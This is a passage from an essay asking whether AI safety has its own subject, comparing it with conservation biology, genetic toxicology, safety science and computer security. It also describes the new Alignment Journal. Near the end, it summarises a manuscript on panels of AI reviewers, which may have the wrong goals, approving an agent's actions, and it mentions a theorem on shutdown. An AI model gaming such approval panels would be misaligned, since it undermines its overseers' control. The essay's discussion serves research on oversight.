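The editors could answer that a claim about all networks has a different subject from a claim about one network, just as veterinary science is about more than one sick horse. They might add that developers replace their models so often that a finding about one model can be out of date by the time a journal prints it. These are good reasons to prefer general results, which may stay useful for longer, especially for a journal concerned with systems that don't exist yet. But they don't show that general and single-model papers have different subjects, because papers on the same subject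 can differ in how long they stay useful.

The list of welcome topics is also hard to bring under one subject. It includes game theory, causal inference, statistical physics, learning theory, moral philosophy, mechanism design (how to set rules so that self-interested people produce the outcome you want) and metaethics (what moral claims are about and whether they can be true). Metaethicists and statistical physicists study different kinds of things, and their fields are both on the list because either might help somebody align a superintelligence.

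On this definition, different kinds of work belong to AI safety because they relate to an aligned superintelligence, much as diets and drugs both belong to medicine because they relate to health. But nobody can examine an aligned superintelligence the way a doctor can examine a healthy person. The editors have to judge whether a paper is related to something that may never exist and that their contributors disagree about.

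The journal is currently unlikely to review papers on human-AI interaction, cognitive science and mathematical psychology, security engineering, or the ethics, governance and social effects of AI. The editors say that this choice of topics reflects the expertise of the editorial board and may change as the board grows. A journal can't review a paper well if nobody on its board knows the right referees. The exclusions don't follow from the journal's subject, since human psychology, for example, is relevant to aligning AI with human values, and the editors don't claim otherwise.

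A paper within the scope must still meet the editors' three criteria of correctness, insight and value. Insight means advancing our principled understanding of intelligent systems, which usually takes more than a higher benchmark score. To have value, a paper should be the most useful thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. An editor can only judge value this way if she already knows who the alignment researchers are. Kuhn faced the same circularity with paradigms and communities, and the editors will probably escape it as he did, by identifying the community first, which in practice means asking people they know.

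They reject several common kinds of paper without review:

- papers that present a benchmark or a dataset
- evaluations of what a model can do, or tends to do, with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- training techniques that the authors justify mainly by performance
- attacks on models, and defences against them, that don't engage with theory
- position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without much synthesis

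Much of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini count as AI safety is in this list or among the excluded topics, including most red-teaming and nearly all governance. The editors' choice is reasonable, since they run a journal for one kind of alignment research, and a discipline can have journals much narrower than itself. But the journal's scope can't serve as a definition of AI safety. It would be a poor definition even of alignment, since plenty of alignment research consists of the training techniques and evaluations that the editors turn away.

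### A field without a paradigm

People in alignment research often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", after Kuhn's name for the period before a science has model solutions that its researchers accept. This may be a simpler reason why nobody can state the field's subject. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation by a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, says that alignment researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods. The group therefore describes many of its own research problems as attempts to find definitions. John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, has argued that the field is pre-paradigmatic too. The first step of his research plan was to sort out the field's confusions about agency, including his own.

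Dovetail adds that researchers agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems, which would put them ahead of the early students of electricity Kuhn described. Darden and Maull might say that alignment has a central problem but lacks the techniques to make it a field. But researchers may not agree even on the problems, since a decision theorist and someone who trains chatbots may both say they work on alignment and mean different things by it.

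If alignment is pre-paradigmatic, any definition by subject matter is premature, because it would favour one school over the others. A definition in terms of agents, for example, suits people who expect language models to become goal-directed. Referees from different schools will disagree about whether a paper is good, as well as whether it belongs in the field. Newcomers can't learn by working through solved problems, so they will tend to adopt their teachers' outlook. Funders have a reason to support several approaches, since nobody can say which will succeed. Some careful work on current models may turn out to be useless under the theory that the field eventually accepts.

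It is not obvious how a researcher should try to give alignment a paradigm. Franklin's success with the Leyden jar, which his rivals had also wanted to understand, suggests that she should solve a problem that researchers with quite different approaches recognise as important. The field would then come to share her way of seeing alignment after she had succeeded. Some people think she should instead spend a lot of time explaining her view so that the field can arrive at a common one.

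The word "pre-paradigmatic" also suggests that a paradigm will come, and some people object that engineering fields never needed one. Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences like physics, in which people want to understand something and may disagree about what would count as understanding it. Alignment researchers want to make something, so they can agree on the goal while disagreeing about the means. Roman builders had no theory of forces, but some of their arches still stand. Modern engineers choose between arches and suspension bridges according to the site, without expecting one design to prove the other wrong.

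The objection goes slightly too far. Engineering students do learn from solved problems, much as physics students do, and an engineer who calculates the load on a beam is using mechanics, which clearly has a paradigm. Builders also learned from bridges that collapsed, but people who fear a superintelligence don't expect many attempts, so they want something like mechanics in advance. The lack of an agreed theory is a serious problem for them, but it hardly affects an engineer who tests a car's vision in fog. The label probably fits the theory of agents better than it fits robustness or interpretability, where researchers have working systems to experiment on.

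### Bridges that stay up

Some people think AI safety shouldn't have its own subject, because making a thing safe is part of making it properly. People credit Russell with the remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that stay up, since they just call it building bridges. The remark may come from his interview with the journal *Science*, *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, but the attribution is uncertain. He certainly holds the view behind it, since he says in another interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), that the goal of the whole field should be AI that is "provably aligned" with human values.

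Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also compared AI development to bridge building in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He said that a civil engineer who thinks of a new way to build a bridge won't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". Barto was complaining about how developers release their products, whereas the remark credited to Russell is about what the job of building AI includes.

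Russell gave the fullest version of his argument in the 2024 talk. He called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it suggests that AI systems arrive and a separate group of people then has to make them safe. He compared this to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and someone being assigned to make its contents harmless. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, and he said that AI itself, not AI safety, has to become more like aviation and nuclear power.

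Russell also told a story in which the aviation industry gave up on the Wright brothers' machine and bred larger and larger birds to carry passengers. When the breeders asked for a certificate, the regulator pointed out that the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, so the breeders lobbied to get rid of the regulations. His point is that AI companies chose a technology about which nobody can make confident safety claims, and now complain that such claims are too much to ask for.

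*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* gives some support to the idea that safety work belongs with the people who build the systems. It finds that theorists neglect mistakes made in ordinary engineering work, such as specifying a task or integrating and maintaining a system, even though safety problems are often most serious and easiest to fix there. The people who do that work are best placed to prevent the mistakes.

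The comparison is weaker for what bridge engineers know. They use safety factors. With a factor of 3, a beam meant to carry 100 tonnes must be able to bear 300. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) explains why this works better for some dangers than for others. Steel manufacturers can say quite precisely how much the strength of their beams varies. Oscillations are much harder to estimate, because the bridge's movement feeds back on itself, and the paper predicts even less tractable feedback in an AI system that learns by interacting with people. Where engineers can't calculate a margin, they rely on a safety culture to help them choose one. AI developers could adopt such a culture, but they lack figures comparable to the steel manufacturers'.

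At the end of the same talk, Russell called for an international association for AI safety, a global conference and a very large research institute. He can consistently hold that every AI developer ought to build safe systems and that other people need to organise as long as developers fail to do so. His argument is about what AI research should become. If it succeeded, AI safety might eventually be absorbed into AI research, but it could still have a subject of its own today.

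### When a safety score measures ability

If safety is part of building AI well, better AI might be safer without any special effort, and a separate field would have less to do. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues looked for signs of this by checking how closely common chat models' scores on a range of safety benchmarks followed the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them.

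Ren and colleagues used correlations to measure how closely models' safety scores track their general ability. A correlation of 0 means that general ability doesn't help in a straight-line prediction of a model's safety score, and a correlation of 1 means that the prediction is perfect. At 0.9, general ability would account for about 81 per cent of the variation in safety scores, since the share is the square of the correlation. Across dozens of models and benchmarks, many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. A company could improve its score on such a benchmark just by training a bigger model, and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on what they call differential safety progress, which is improvement in safety out of proportion to improvement in everything else.

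Their test is a sensible guide to where extra effort is needed, but it doesn't mark the boundary of a subject. A vision system that reads road signs better is both more capable and safer, and the safety gain is real even if engineers call it a capability gain. A correlation also depends on which models exist. The chat models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and models trained differently might give different results. The paper acknowledges that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Scores based on the alphabetical order of models' names, for example, would probably have little to do with capabilities or safety.

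By 2026 the Alignment Journal had adopted a stricter policy than this research requires. Its editors reject benchmark papers without review, whatever the correlation, and don't count improvements in capabilities unrelated to alignment as evidence of insight. They require a theoretical contribution whether a paper's benchmark measures safety or capabilities, and they haven't found a better way to separate the two.

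### The same methods with a different aim

Capabilities researchers and safety researchers can study the same networks with the same methods and still have reason to form separate fields. Bookkeepers and auditors, for example, both work on a company's accounts using the same arithmetic. But auditors look for what is wrong with the accounts and need some independence from the people who prepared them, so it would be a mistake to merge the two professions because they share a subject.

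Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore don't see an overlap in methods as an objection, and the comparison with auditors partly supports them. It shows that an aim can justify separate training, employers and standards. AI safety has a similar reason to be independent of capabilities research, since a developer who wants to release a model next month may not look very hard for reasons to delay it. But auditors also have a definite object to examine, the accounts, and fairly settled rules about what counts as an error. The comparison doesn't identify an equally definite object for AI safety.

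### The six projects by object

The object-based definitions classify the six test projects quite differently. "Disputed" means the same as in the earlier table. Whether the study of internal features is about an agent depends on whether language models have goals. The study bears on alignment if the researchers are looking for signs that a model states things it represents as false, but probably not if they are looking for features that represent cities. The hiring model may not be a neural network, and its bias is a failure of alignment only if the employer wanted fair scores.

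A self-driving car is an agent, but its vision system is only part of one. The licensing proposal is about companies that train neural networks, and the biology trial measures what people can do with a network's help, so it is debatable whether networks are the subject of either. A chatbot that helps a novice in the biology trial does what the novice wants, but perhaps not what its designers want. The last column assumes that the researchers submit each project to the Alignment Journal as described, without adding a theory.

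| Project | Agents in general | Trained neural networks | System's and designers' goals | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem on shutdown | In | Out | In | In |
| Study of a language model's internal features | Disputed | In | Disputed | Out |
| Audit of a hiring model for racial bias | Out | Disputed | Disputed | Out |
| Robustness test of a self-driving car's vision | Disputed | In | Out | Out |
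| Proposal to license large training runs | Out | Disputed | Out | Out |
| Trial of chatbots and laboratory biology | Out | Disputed | Disputed | Out |

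## Four fields defined by a danger

None of the definitions by kind of system covers all six test projects, so a wish to prevent harm may still be the main thing AI safety researchers have in common. In a danger-defined field, researchers belong because of the class of harm they want to prevent, whatever they study. Conservation biology, genetic toxicology, safety science and computer security more or less fit this description, and all four have lasted for decades. They differ in how definite an object of study their researchers found, and in how much it mattered if they found none.

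### Species under threat

Conservation biologists want to stop the loss of species and ecosystems. In *What Is Conservation Biology?*, Soulé (1985) warned that people were on course to destroy most tropical forests and millions of species within a lifetime. He described a new science that would supply "principles and tools for preserving biological diversity".

He called it a crisis discipline, whose practitioners have to act before they know all the facts. He wrote that it is related to ecology as surgery is to physiology. In western New Guinea, for example, logging and resettlement were advancing so fast that the Indonesian government set up a system of national parks. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas recommended, but they seemed likely to contain species found nowhere else, which later expeditions confirmed. The government fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and development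 soon ruled out all but minor changes, so biologists who insisted on a full survey first might have had nothing left to protect.

A surgeon can act quickly because physiologists know a good deal about bodies. Soulé wanted conservation biologists to have similar knowledge to rely on, and proposed four "functional postulates" about how natural systems work.

- Many species that live together also evolved together. An insect may depend on a single kind of plant, so when one plant dies out, dozens or even hundreds of small species may go with it.
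- Many ecological processes fail when an area is too small. A fire can destroy every patch of some habitat in a small reserve, but hardly ever in a large one.
- Chance takes over in small populations. Once a population falls below a threshold of somewhere between 10 and 30 individuals, the risk that random births and deaths will wipe it out rises steeply.
- Nature reserves can't keep large, rare animals without help. If a population dies out, others of its kind are unlikely to arrive from outside, and a reserve is too small for new species to evolve in it.

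Biologists can quantify some of this. In each generation a population loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variation, where *N* is its effective size, roughly the number of animals that breed. Soulé's essay includes calculations for captive populations meant to keep at least 90 per cent of their original variation for 200 years. In the simplest version, a species with a generation of ten years has 20 generations in that time, so (1 − 1/(2*N*))²⁰ must be at least 0.9, and *N* must be about 95. If a generation lasts 20 years, about 48 animals are enough. Real breeding programmes need more, because they start with a few founders and lose some variation at the outset.

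Conservation biologists chose to study small populations because they wanted to save them, but small populations behave in the same ways whether or not anyone wants to save them. The field therefore had an object of study from the beginning, and much of the theory it needed already existed in ecology and genetics.

Soulé added four "normative postulates": that the diversity of organisms is good, that ecological complexity is good, that evolution is good, and that living things have value apart from their usefulness to people. He accepted that nobody could test or prove them, but he thought a crisis discipline needed them. The postulates also help distinguish conservation biology from neighbouring fields. A conservation biologist can leave a wounded rabbit to die because she wants to protect populations and natural processes. Soulé thought that conservation and animal welfare should stay politically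 separate. Foresters and fisheries scientists study similar ecosystems, but mostly to maintain a few species that people use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, by contrast, does not include an account of harm.

Soulé compared conservation biology with cancer biology, which also takes its questions and methods from many other fields. In *Revisiting Soule 1985*, an interview years later for Reflections on Papers Past, he couldn't remember exactly why he had picked cancer, but thought it was because both names start with "C". The comparison has a stronger basis, since tumours and dwindling populations are both definite things that people study mainly to prevent a harm.

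Conservation biology quickly gained its own institutions. When the Society for Conservation Biology first met, in June 1987, more than 200 people came, and the journal *Conservation Biology* began the same year. By 2012 the society had over 10,000 members. Governments, zoos and conservation charities wanted advice on breeding programmes and where to put parks, so biologists could make careers in the field both inside and outside universities.

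Conservationists then disagreed about the field's scope. In *What Is Conservation Science?*, Kareiva and Marvier (2012) agreed with Soulé that it was still a crisis discipline, but wanted its members to rely more on systematic evidence, as doctors had learned to do. They mainly objected that Soulé had left out human well-being. They proposed a broader "conservation science" that would aim to benefit both people and wildlife, and draw on economics, psychology and political science as much as biology.

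Kareiva and Marvier replaced all eight of Soulé's postulates. On the factual side, they said that no place is free of human influence and that nature often recovers from damage. Puerto Rico lost nearly all its forest, and a standard calculation based on the remaining area would have predicted that only one or two species of forest bird would survive. Almost all of them did, many in coffee plantations until the forest grew back. On the practical side, they wanted conservationists to work with companies and to stop driving poor people off their land. They pointed out that expelling people can also harm wildlife. In one Indian national park, the habitat deteriorated after the authorities banned grazing.

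Critics replied that conservationists had worked on farmed and logged land for decades, and that none of the new principles would limit what people take from nature. Kareiva and Marvier answered in *Shared Conservation Goals But Differing Views* (2013) that they had mainly described how the field had changed rather than prescribed what it should become. This is hard to believe, because their earlier paper listed what conservationists "must" do and its last sentence began "we are advocating". Cases like Puerto Rico can help settle how well nature recovers, but not whether people should protect it for its own sake.

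This dispute resembles the one between people who want AI safety to cover every harm and people who want it to concentrate on extinction. But when theirs began, conservation biologists already had a society, a journal and a generation of students, and they could argue about the field's purpose while agreeing on most of its biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* describes the field as a scientific discipline with theories, models, experiments and fieldwork, even though its members still disagree about what biodiversity is and whether it should be their central concern.

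### Chemicals that damage genes

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered at the University of Edinburgh that mustard gas causes mutations. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel 2004) describes how geneticists spent the next two decades using such chemicals mostly as tools, since changing a gene helps show what it does. In the late 1960s a few of them began to worry about chemicals outside the laboratory. Food preservatives, cosmetics and medicines had passed the usual tests for poisons, but those tests didn't cover genetic damage. If a chemical damaged the genes in people's eggs or sperm, their descendants might inherit the damage for generations.

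These geneticists founded the Environmental Mutagen Society early in 1969 (a mutagen is anything that causes mutations). The society had 87 members that June and 452 a year later, from more than thirty disciplines and departments. Researchers already had a journal, *Mutation Research*, founded in 1964. By 1976 they had started four more, along with eight sister societies in North America, Europe and Asia.

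They also had new tests, the best known of which was the Ames test, developed by the biochemist Bruce Ames. It uses bacteria that have lost the ability to make a nutrient they need. A technician exposes them to a chemical, puts them on a dish with almost none of the nutrient, and counts the colonies that grow. Each colony comes from a bacterium that has regained the ability through a mutation, so a chemical that produces many more colonies than usual is probably a mutagen. Laboratories anywhere could learn the procedure, which made it the sort of thing Ankeny and Leonelli would include in a repertoire.

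Through the 1960s, mutation researchers organised themselves around the organisms they used, such as fruit flies or bacteria, and seldom compared results between laboratories. Frickel argues that somebody had to persuade them that "environmental mutagens" were one problem, and that the scientists who did this formed a social movement. These scientists gave public lectures and testified to Congress as well as running experiments and training courses. Participants later told this history as if it had been bound to happen, given the accumulating facts, better tests, public alarm about pollution, and the leadership of Alexander Hollaender, who had founded the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Frickel doesn't think these things were enough without the work of persuasion.

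The biologists at Oak Ridge also had good financial reason to look for a more practical topic, because US federal funding for basic research fell by 10 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1971. Allen (2005), in a review of Frickel's book, lists new money among the things that helped the field to start. The cuts and the new money are compatible, since Congress was turning towards research that promised direct benefits to health.

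In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which added tests for genetic damage to the Environmental Protection Agency's requirements for new chemicals. Companies and regulators now needed people who could run and interpret these tests. Many genetic toxicologists worked in universities and industry, but the core of the field was in federal laboratories and agencies.

For this reason, genetic toxicology doesn't pass Abbott's test for a discipline, which is that its departments hire each other's graduates. Frickel calls it an "interdiscipline", a field whose members deliberately keep its boundaries open so that they can work on a problem with people from other fields. He doesn't regard it as a failed discipline. But a field based in centres and programmes is usually easier to close than one with its own university departments.

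The society's members also argued about scope. Some feared it would lose its "genetic thrust" if it took on other effects of chemicals, and members disagreed about how much the difference between causing mutations and causing cancer mattered. The danger itself was also open to dispute. According to the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, Ames's test made him a hero of the environmental movement, but he later said that people's fears about chemicals were overblown.

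A researcher who comes to think that a danger is small can seem to be arguing against her own field's existence. Genetic toxicologists are fairly well placed to avoid this problem because they study how outside agents change genes and chromosomes. They can find out whether a particular chemical does so, and showing that a common food additive is harmless is still a result in genetic toxicology. The field's original American society still exists, now as the Environmental Mutagenesis and Genomics Society, and drug regulators still require tests for genetic damage.

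### A subject with nothing in it

Safety scientists study how to prevent accidents in workplaces, power stations, aircraft and other risky systems. *Revisiting safety science to better address the new challenges in industrial safety* dates the field to the 1970s and 1980s, when people from engineering, mathematics, sociology, ergonomics and management began to contribute to it. The paper treats the appearance of new journals as a sign that the field had become established. One of these, *Safety Science*, began in 1976 as the *Journal of Occupational Accidents* and took its present name in 1991. A researcher can find and count occupational accidents, but it is less obvious what she should look for when she studies safety.

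In November 2012 the journal invited papers on the foundations of the field. *The foundations of safety science* (Le Coze, 2014) introduced the resulting special issue of eight papers and a postscript by Andrew Hale. Hollnagel raised the most radical question in *Is safety a subject for science?*. He doubted that safety, as people usually understood it, could be the subject of a science, and he wasn't interested in whether safety science counted as a proper science.

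People generally define safety by what happens when it is absent. Suppose one factory had three serious accidents last year and another had none. Investigators could study the three accidents, but if safety is only the absence of accidents, they would have nothing to examine at the second factory. Safety researchers would then study only places where safety was missing. Hollnagel concluded that they should define safety by what happens when it is present, and should study situations in which nothing goes wrong. For example, they might watch how nurses on an ordinary shift notice and correct a wrong dose.

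Aristotle would probably have been less worried, since he thought that the same science studies both of a pair of opposites. But doctors can describe a healthy heart without mentioning disease, and Hollnagel is right that safety scientists need a comparable description of a safe factory. He proposes studying everything that goes right, but most work goes well most of the time, so a researcher needs some way to tell which parts of it keep people safe. For that, she will probably have to look at accidents again.

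Aven (2014), in *What is safety science?*, tried to define both the discipline and the process by which its members produce knowledge, and argued that they needed a broader view of uncertainty. Uncertainty suggests one answer to Hollnagel, which is that researchers can study safety even in a factory that has had no accidents. A storage tank with a corroded valve is less safe than one with a sound valve, even if neither leaks this year. Researchers can measure the corrosion, find out what the operators know about it, and ask how confident anyone should be in a forecast.

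In *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins treated the field's boundaries as a practical matter for editors and reviewers. He thought they were negotiable and depended on who belonged to the safety science community at the time. The Alignment Journal's editors take a similar approach when they exclude some topics because nobody on their board knows them well. This is a sensible way to run a journal, but a newcomer can't learn from it what safety science is about.

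Hopkins also had doubts about the field's most popular theories. Normal accident theory holds that some systems are so complex and so tightly connected that serious accidents are bound to happen. Researchers on high reliability organisations study places, such as aircraft carriers, that do dangerous work with few accidents. Hopkins couldn't see what resilience engineering, the approach Hollnagel is best known for, added to this.

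He also described a paradox about accident inquiries. Governments set them up to learn how to prevent the next accident, but knowing why one accident happened isn't enough to know how to prevent another. Suppose a train passes a red signal and crashes because the driver has fallen asleep. Shorter shifts, a second driver or automatic brakes might each have prevented the crash, and an investigator needs further evidence to choose between them. AI safety researchers will face the same problem whenever they find out why a model misbehaved.

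The argument continued after 2014. Hollnagel contrasted "Safety-I", which he said was what engineers currently did to prevent accidents, with his own "Safety-II". Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replied that his description of Safety-I bore "very little or no resemblance" to anything safety engineers had done for at least 70 years. An engineer who looks for hazards in a design before anyone builds it isn't waiting for an accident. Leveson had worked in safety engineering for 40 years with degrees in mathematics, management and computer science, so it was possible to spend a career on safety after training in something else. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found researchers still divided over Safety-I and Safety-II, and over how to deal with "non-events". They had worked on safety for forty years or more without agreeing on what it is.

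### Security that nobody can observe

Computer security researchers try to protect computers and data from attackers. In computer science, the main conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other fields, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has met since 1980. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, a paper for its 2017 meeting, Herley and van Oorschot complained that their colleagues ignored lessons that most other scientists had learned long ago.

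One lesson comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. Herley and van Oorschot argue that a common kind of security claim fails this test. Their example is the rule that a secure password must have at least eight characters, including letters, digits and special characters.

1. To refute the rule, somebody would have to find a secure password that breaks it.
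2. Anyone can observe that a password is insecure, because an attacker guesses it. But nobody can observe that a password is secure, since an attacker may guess it tomorrow.
3. So if "secure" means that no harm will come, no observation could refute the rule.
4. An expert can instead define a secure password as one that would withstand, say, 100 trillion guesses. It is then possible to check whether a password is secure, but a claim about what security requires only repeats the definition. It says nothing about whether real attackers will make more guesses than that, or will steal the password in some other way.

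Unfortunately, precautions accumulate as a result, because an attack can show that a set of them is insufficient, but nothing can show that any one of them is unnecessary. For example, from the late 1970s experts told people to put capitals, digits and symbols in their passwords, assuming that people would then choose something close to a random string. They also recommended, rightly, that computers store passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what people were choosing. It took about three decades for researchers to get the data to check, and they found that the rules didn't have the predicted effect.

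Red-teamers who test AI models face the same asymmetry. They can show that a model is unsafe by getting it to do something harmful, but if they fail, they may not have tried the right thing. A claim that some safeguard is necessary for AI safety would also be very hard to refute.

Herley and van Oorschot want researchers to make claims about outcomes, because evidence can show such claims to be wrong. For instance, many organisations required staff to change their passwords regularly, on the assumption that a new password would be hard to guess from the old one. One group of researchers tested this assumption on passwords people had chosen under such a policy, and found that many were easy to guess from the previous ones.

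Mathematical proof doesn't remove the need for evidence. Cryptographers had proved that a variant of SSH, a widely used system for secure connections, was secure, but other researchers then attacked it successfully. The proof didn't account for differences in how real programs reported errors. By sending small pieces of scrambled text and watching the responses, the attackers could recover a little of the original message at a time. The mathematics was correct, but a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and it takes evidence to show that a particular system meets them. Likewise, we won't know whether the theorem on shutdown applies to an actual AI system until somebody shows that the system has the preferences the theorem describes.

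Some security researchers answer that their subject is special because attackers are intelligent and adapt to every new defence, software changes from month to month, and nobody has found laws of security like those of physics. Herley and van Oorschot point out that disease-causing organisms also evolve and that most biologists work without laws of nature. They add that people in unscientific fields often claim their subject is unique. An attacker who reads the latest research is arguably a harder opponent than a bacterium. That affects how long a finding stays true, but researchers can still test it during that time.

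In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym argued instead that complaints about security research usually assume a picture of science that philosophers have since largely modified or rejected. In their view, researchers already practise a science of security when they make structured observations, look for explanations, and let specialists from several fields check those explanations. They would rather ask why this science produces disappointing results. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Herley and van Oorschot also think that falsification is an imperfect test and that security researchers shouldn't try to imitate physics. Thirty years of untested advice about passwords would still be a failure under a more modern philosophy of science.

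The US government had already spent years trying to make the field more scientific. *Science of Security* (van Oorschot, 2018) lists a programme sponsored by the National Security Agency (NSA) from 2008, a report for the Department of Defense in 2010 and another from the National Academies in 2017. Herley and van Oorschot found no agreed definition of a science of security in any of this work. Dan Geer, who helped to judge the NSA's prize for the best paper, wrote that even the judges had quite different ideas of what such a science would be. In *Make Security Scientific Again*, Swierzy and Pohl (2025), of the University of Bonn, used Herley and van Oorschot's 2017 paper for a talk on whether their own research was scientific.

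Computer security grew anyway. Universities now offer degrees in it, and banks, hospitals, software companies and governments hire the graduates because criminals and hostile states keep breaking into computers. An employer whose customers' data has just been stolen needs help whether or not philosophers agree about the field. Kuhn set medicine and technology apart from other sciences for much the same reason.

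### Survivors and a field that was absorbed

| | Conservation biology | Genetic toxicology | Safety science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Loss of species and ecosystems | Genetic damage from chemicals and other agents | Accidents, especially in industry | Attacks on computers and data |
| Common object | Species, populations and ecosystems under pressure | How outside agents change genes and chromosomes | Disputed | Computer systems under attack, with no agreed theory of security |
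| Journal, society or meeting | *Conservation Biology* and the society's first annual meeting (both 1987) | *Mutation Research* (1964), Environmental Mutagen Society (1969) | *Safety Science* (1976, under its present name since 1991) | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (1980) |
| Careers | Universities, charities, zoos, government | Mainly government laboratories, also universities and industry | Industry and universities | Companies, government, universities |
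| Recurring dispute | Whether to protect nature for its own sake or for people too | How far to go beyond genetic damage | Whether to study accidents or ordinary work | Whether the research is scientific |
| State of the field | Established discipline | Established interdiscipline | Active, without agreed foundations | Large, without agreed foundations |

Conservation biology is good evidence that researchers can organise around a danger and still have a subject of their own. It helped that the danger threatens one kind of thing, because biologists could start by asking what species need to survive and add threats as they found them. AI safety is named after the source of the danger, and the victim might be a job applicant, a pedestrian or everyone alive. Researchers therefore can't work out what AI safety is about by studying what they want to protect.

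Genetic toxicology shows that people from many disciplines can build a field within a decade if the danger works through one mechanism and there are tests for it. A law requiring those tests can then create jobs in the field. If a government required safety tests before the release of every large AI model, it would create a similar demand for evaluators. But AI systems cause harm in many ways, so a field built around such a law might cover only part of what people now call AI safety.

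Safety science most strongly supports the view that AI safety can manage without an agreed subject. Its members never settled what safety is, yet they have kept a journal going since the 1970s. Computer security similarly suggests that a field can offer degrees and jobs without an agreed subject. But it also shows that people who fear a danger will adopt untested precautions, and that an established profession can go on recommending them for decades.

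All four fields survived, so they can't show how often fields defined by a danger fail. They are also easy to find, partly because their members wrote essays on what the field was and historians or philosophers took an interest. Frickel quotes the historian Lynn Nyhart's remark that even moderate successes in science are "rarely written about". A group that gave up after a few workshops would be even harder to trace.

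Eugenics did disappear as a named field. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists feared that the inherited quality of populations was declining because people they considered unfit were having too many children. They had societies, a professorship at University College London and, from 1925, a journal, *Annals of Eugenics*. Their fear owed much to prejudice about class and race and to mistakes about heredity, and governments used it to justify sterilising people by force. In 1954 the journal became *Annals of Human Genetics*. Sound work on how people inherit diseases continued in human genetics, a field named after what its members study.

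Eugenics is an unusual case, because it ended in disgrace and the danger was never what its supporters claimed. It still suggests that when people stop believing in the danger that defines a field, the parts with their own subject matter may join another discipline, while the rest lose their purpose. If nobody feared AI any more, researchers would probably still study what goes on inside neural networks, but it is hard to see why anyone would keep drafting licences for large training runs.

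## Journals, conferences, degrees and jobs in AI safety

AI safety researchers began with web forums, workshops and jobs, whereas mutation researchers had a journal before they had a society. In 2026, some AI safety researchers opened a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research. By then, many in the field already had employers, funders and readers, and didn't need to publish in a journal to continue their work.

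### The Alignment Journal

The managing editors of the Alignment Journal, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, planned to open it to all authors in October 2026. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open. At that time, its home page showed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. The editors had found three of the nine reviewers they wanted.

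One of the four manuscripts is about AI agents that need permission before they act. People can't check every step, so a company might ask a panel of other AI systems to approve each action, but those systems may have the wrong goals too. Suppose the agent's owner cares equally about speed and privacy, while one reviewer cares only about speed and another only about privacy. An action that both honestly prefer to the safe default must also be better for her, even though neither shares her goals. But if an action can pass despite one objection, the panel could approve a fast action that ruins her privacy. With two reviewers of each kind, she can safely ignore one objection, because at least one of each kind must still have approved. The manuscript proves a general version of this result, which states what a panel must be like for its owner to safely ignore a given number of objections.

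A game theorist with no interest in AI could check that proof, but would find it harder to judge whether real AI reviewers meet the condition or whether anyone working on alignment needs the result. The journal's founders want referees who can also answer those questions.

The Alignment Journal also pays its referees, which few journals do. The tentative schedule it published before opening offered $100 plus $20 a page for a standard review, double that for an excellent one, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrived a week early would earn $100 + $400 + $100 = $600. The founders think about $3,000 a paper is reasonable to spend on reviewing, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

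One reviewer of each accepted paper also writes a short public guide to it, for a further fee. The founders first called this a reviewer abstract and now call it a review summary. The reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who is likely to find the paper worth reading. The authors don't have to agree with the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording. Under the published plan, reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, and the journal publishes their names by default once it accepts the paper.

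The founders had tried some of this in 2025 at ODYSSEY, a conference in a series on the mathematics of alignment. Reviewing cost about $850 a paper, and authors and reviewers rarely disagreed about the abstracts. The first reports arrived promptly, but later replies were slow. When the founders described the trial, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme, so the trial is weak evidence that paying reviewers improves reviews.

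The summaries may matter more than the payments, because a public record of what referees admired and distrusted could help researchers agree on standards. In a later post, the Alignment Journal says that alignment research has "few settled methodological conventions", so somebody has to spell out what a good paper looks like, which referees in older fields can assume readers know. Toulmin thought a discipline needed forums for arguing about its standards. But the journal's referees can only develop standards for the narrow range of research it accepts.

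### Where the papers go now

The founders argue that there is no obvious existing venue for an alignment paper. They were starting a competing venue, so they aren't neutral, but their complaints are specific. Editors of traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature or see why its problems matter. Machine learning conferences accept some good safety research, but their reviewers are rushed, and the founders think the conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capabilities. Workshops sometimes take unusual work, but they filter it badly and don't give authors a formal publication to show a hiring committee. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, reaches readers immediately, but usually only the most popular posts get a thorough expert review.

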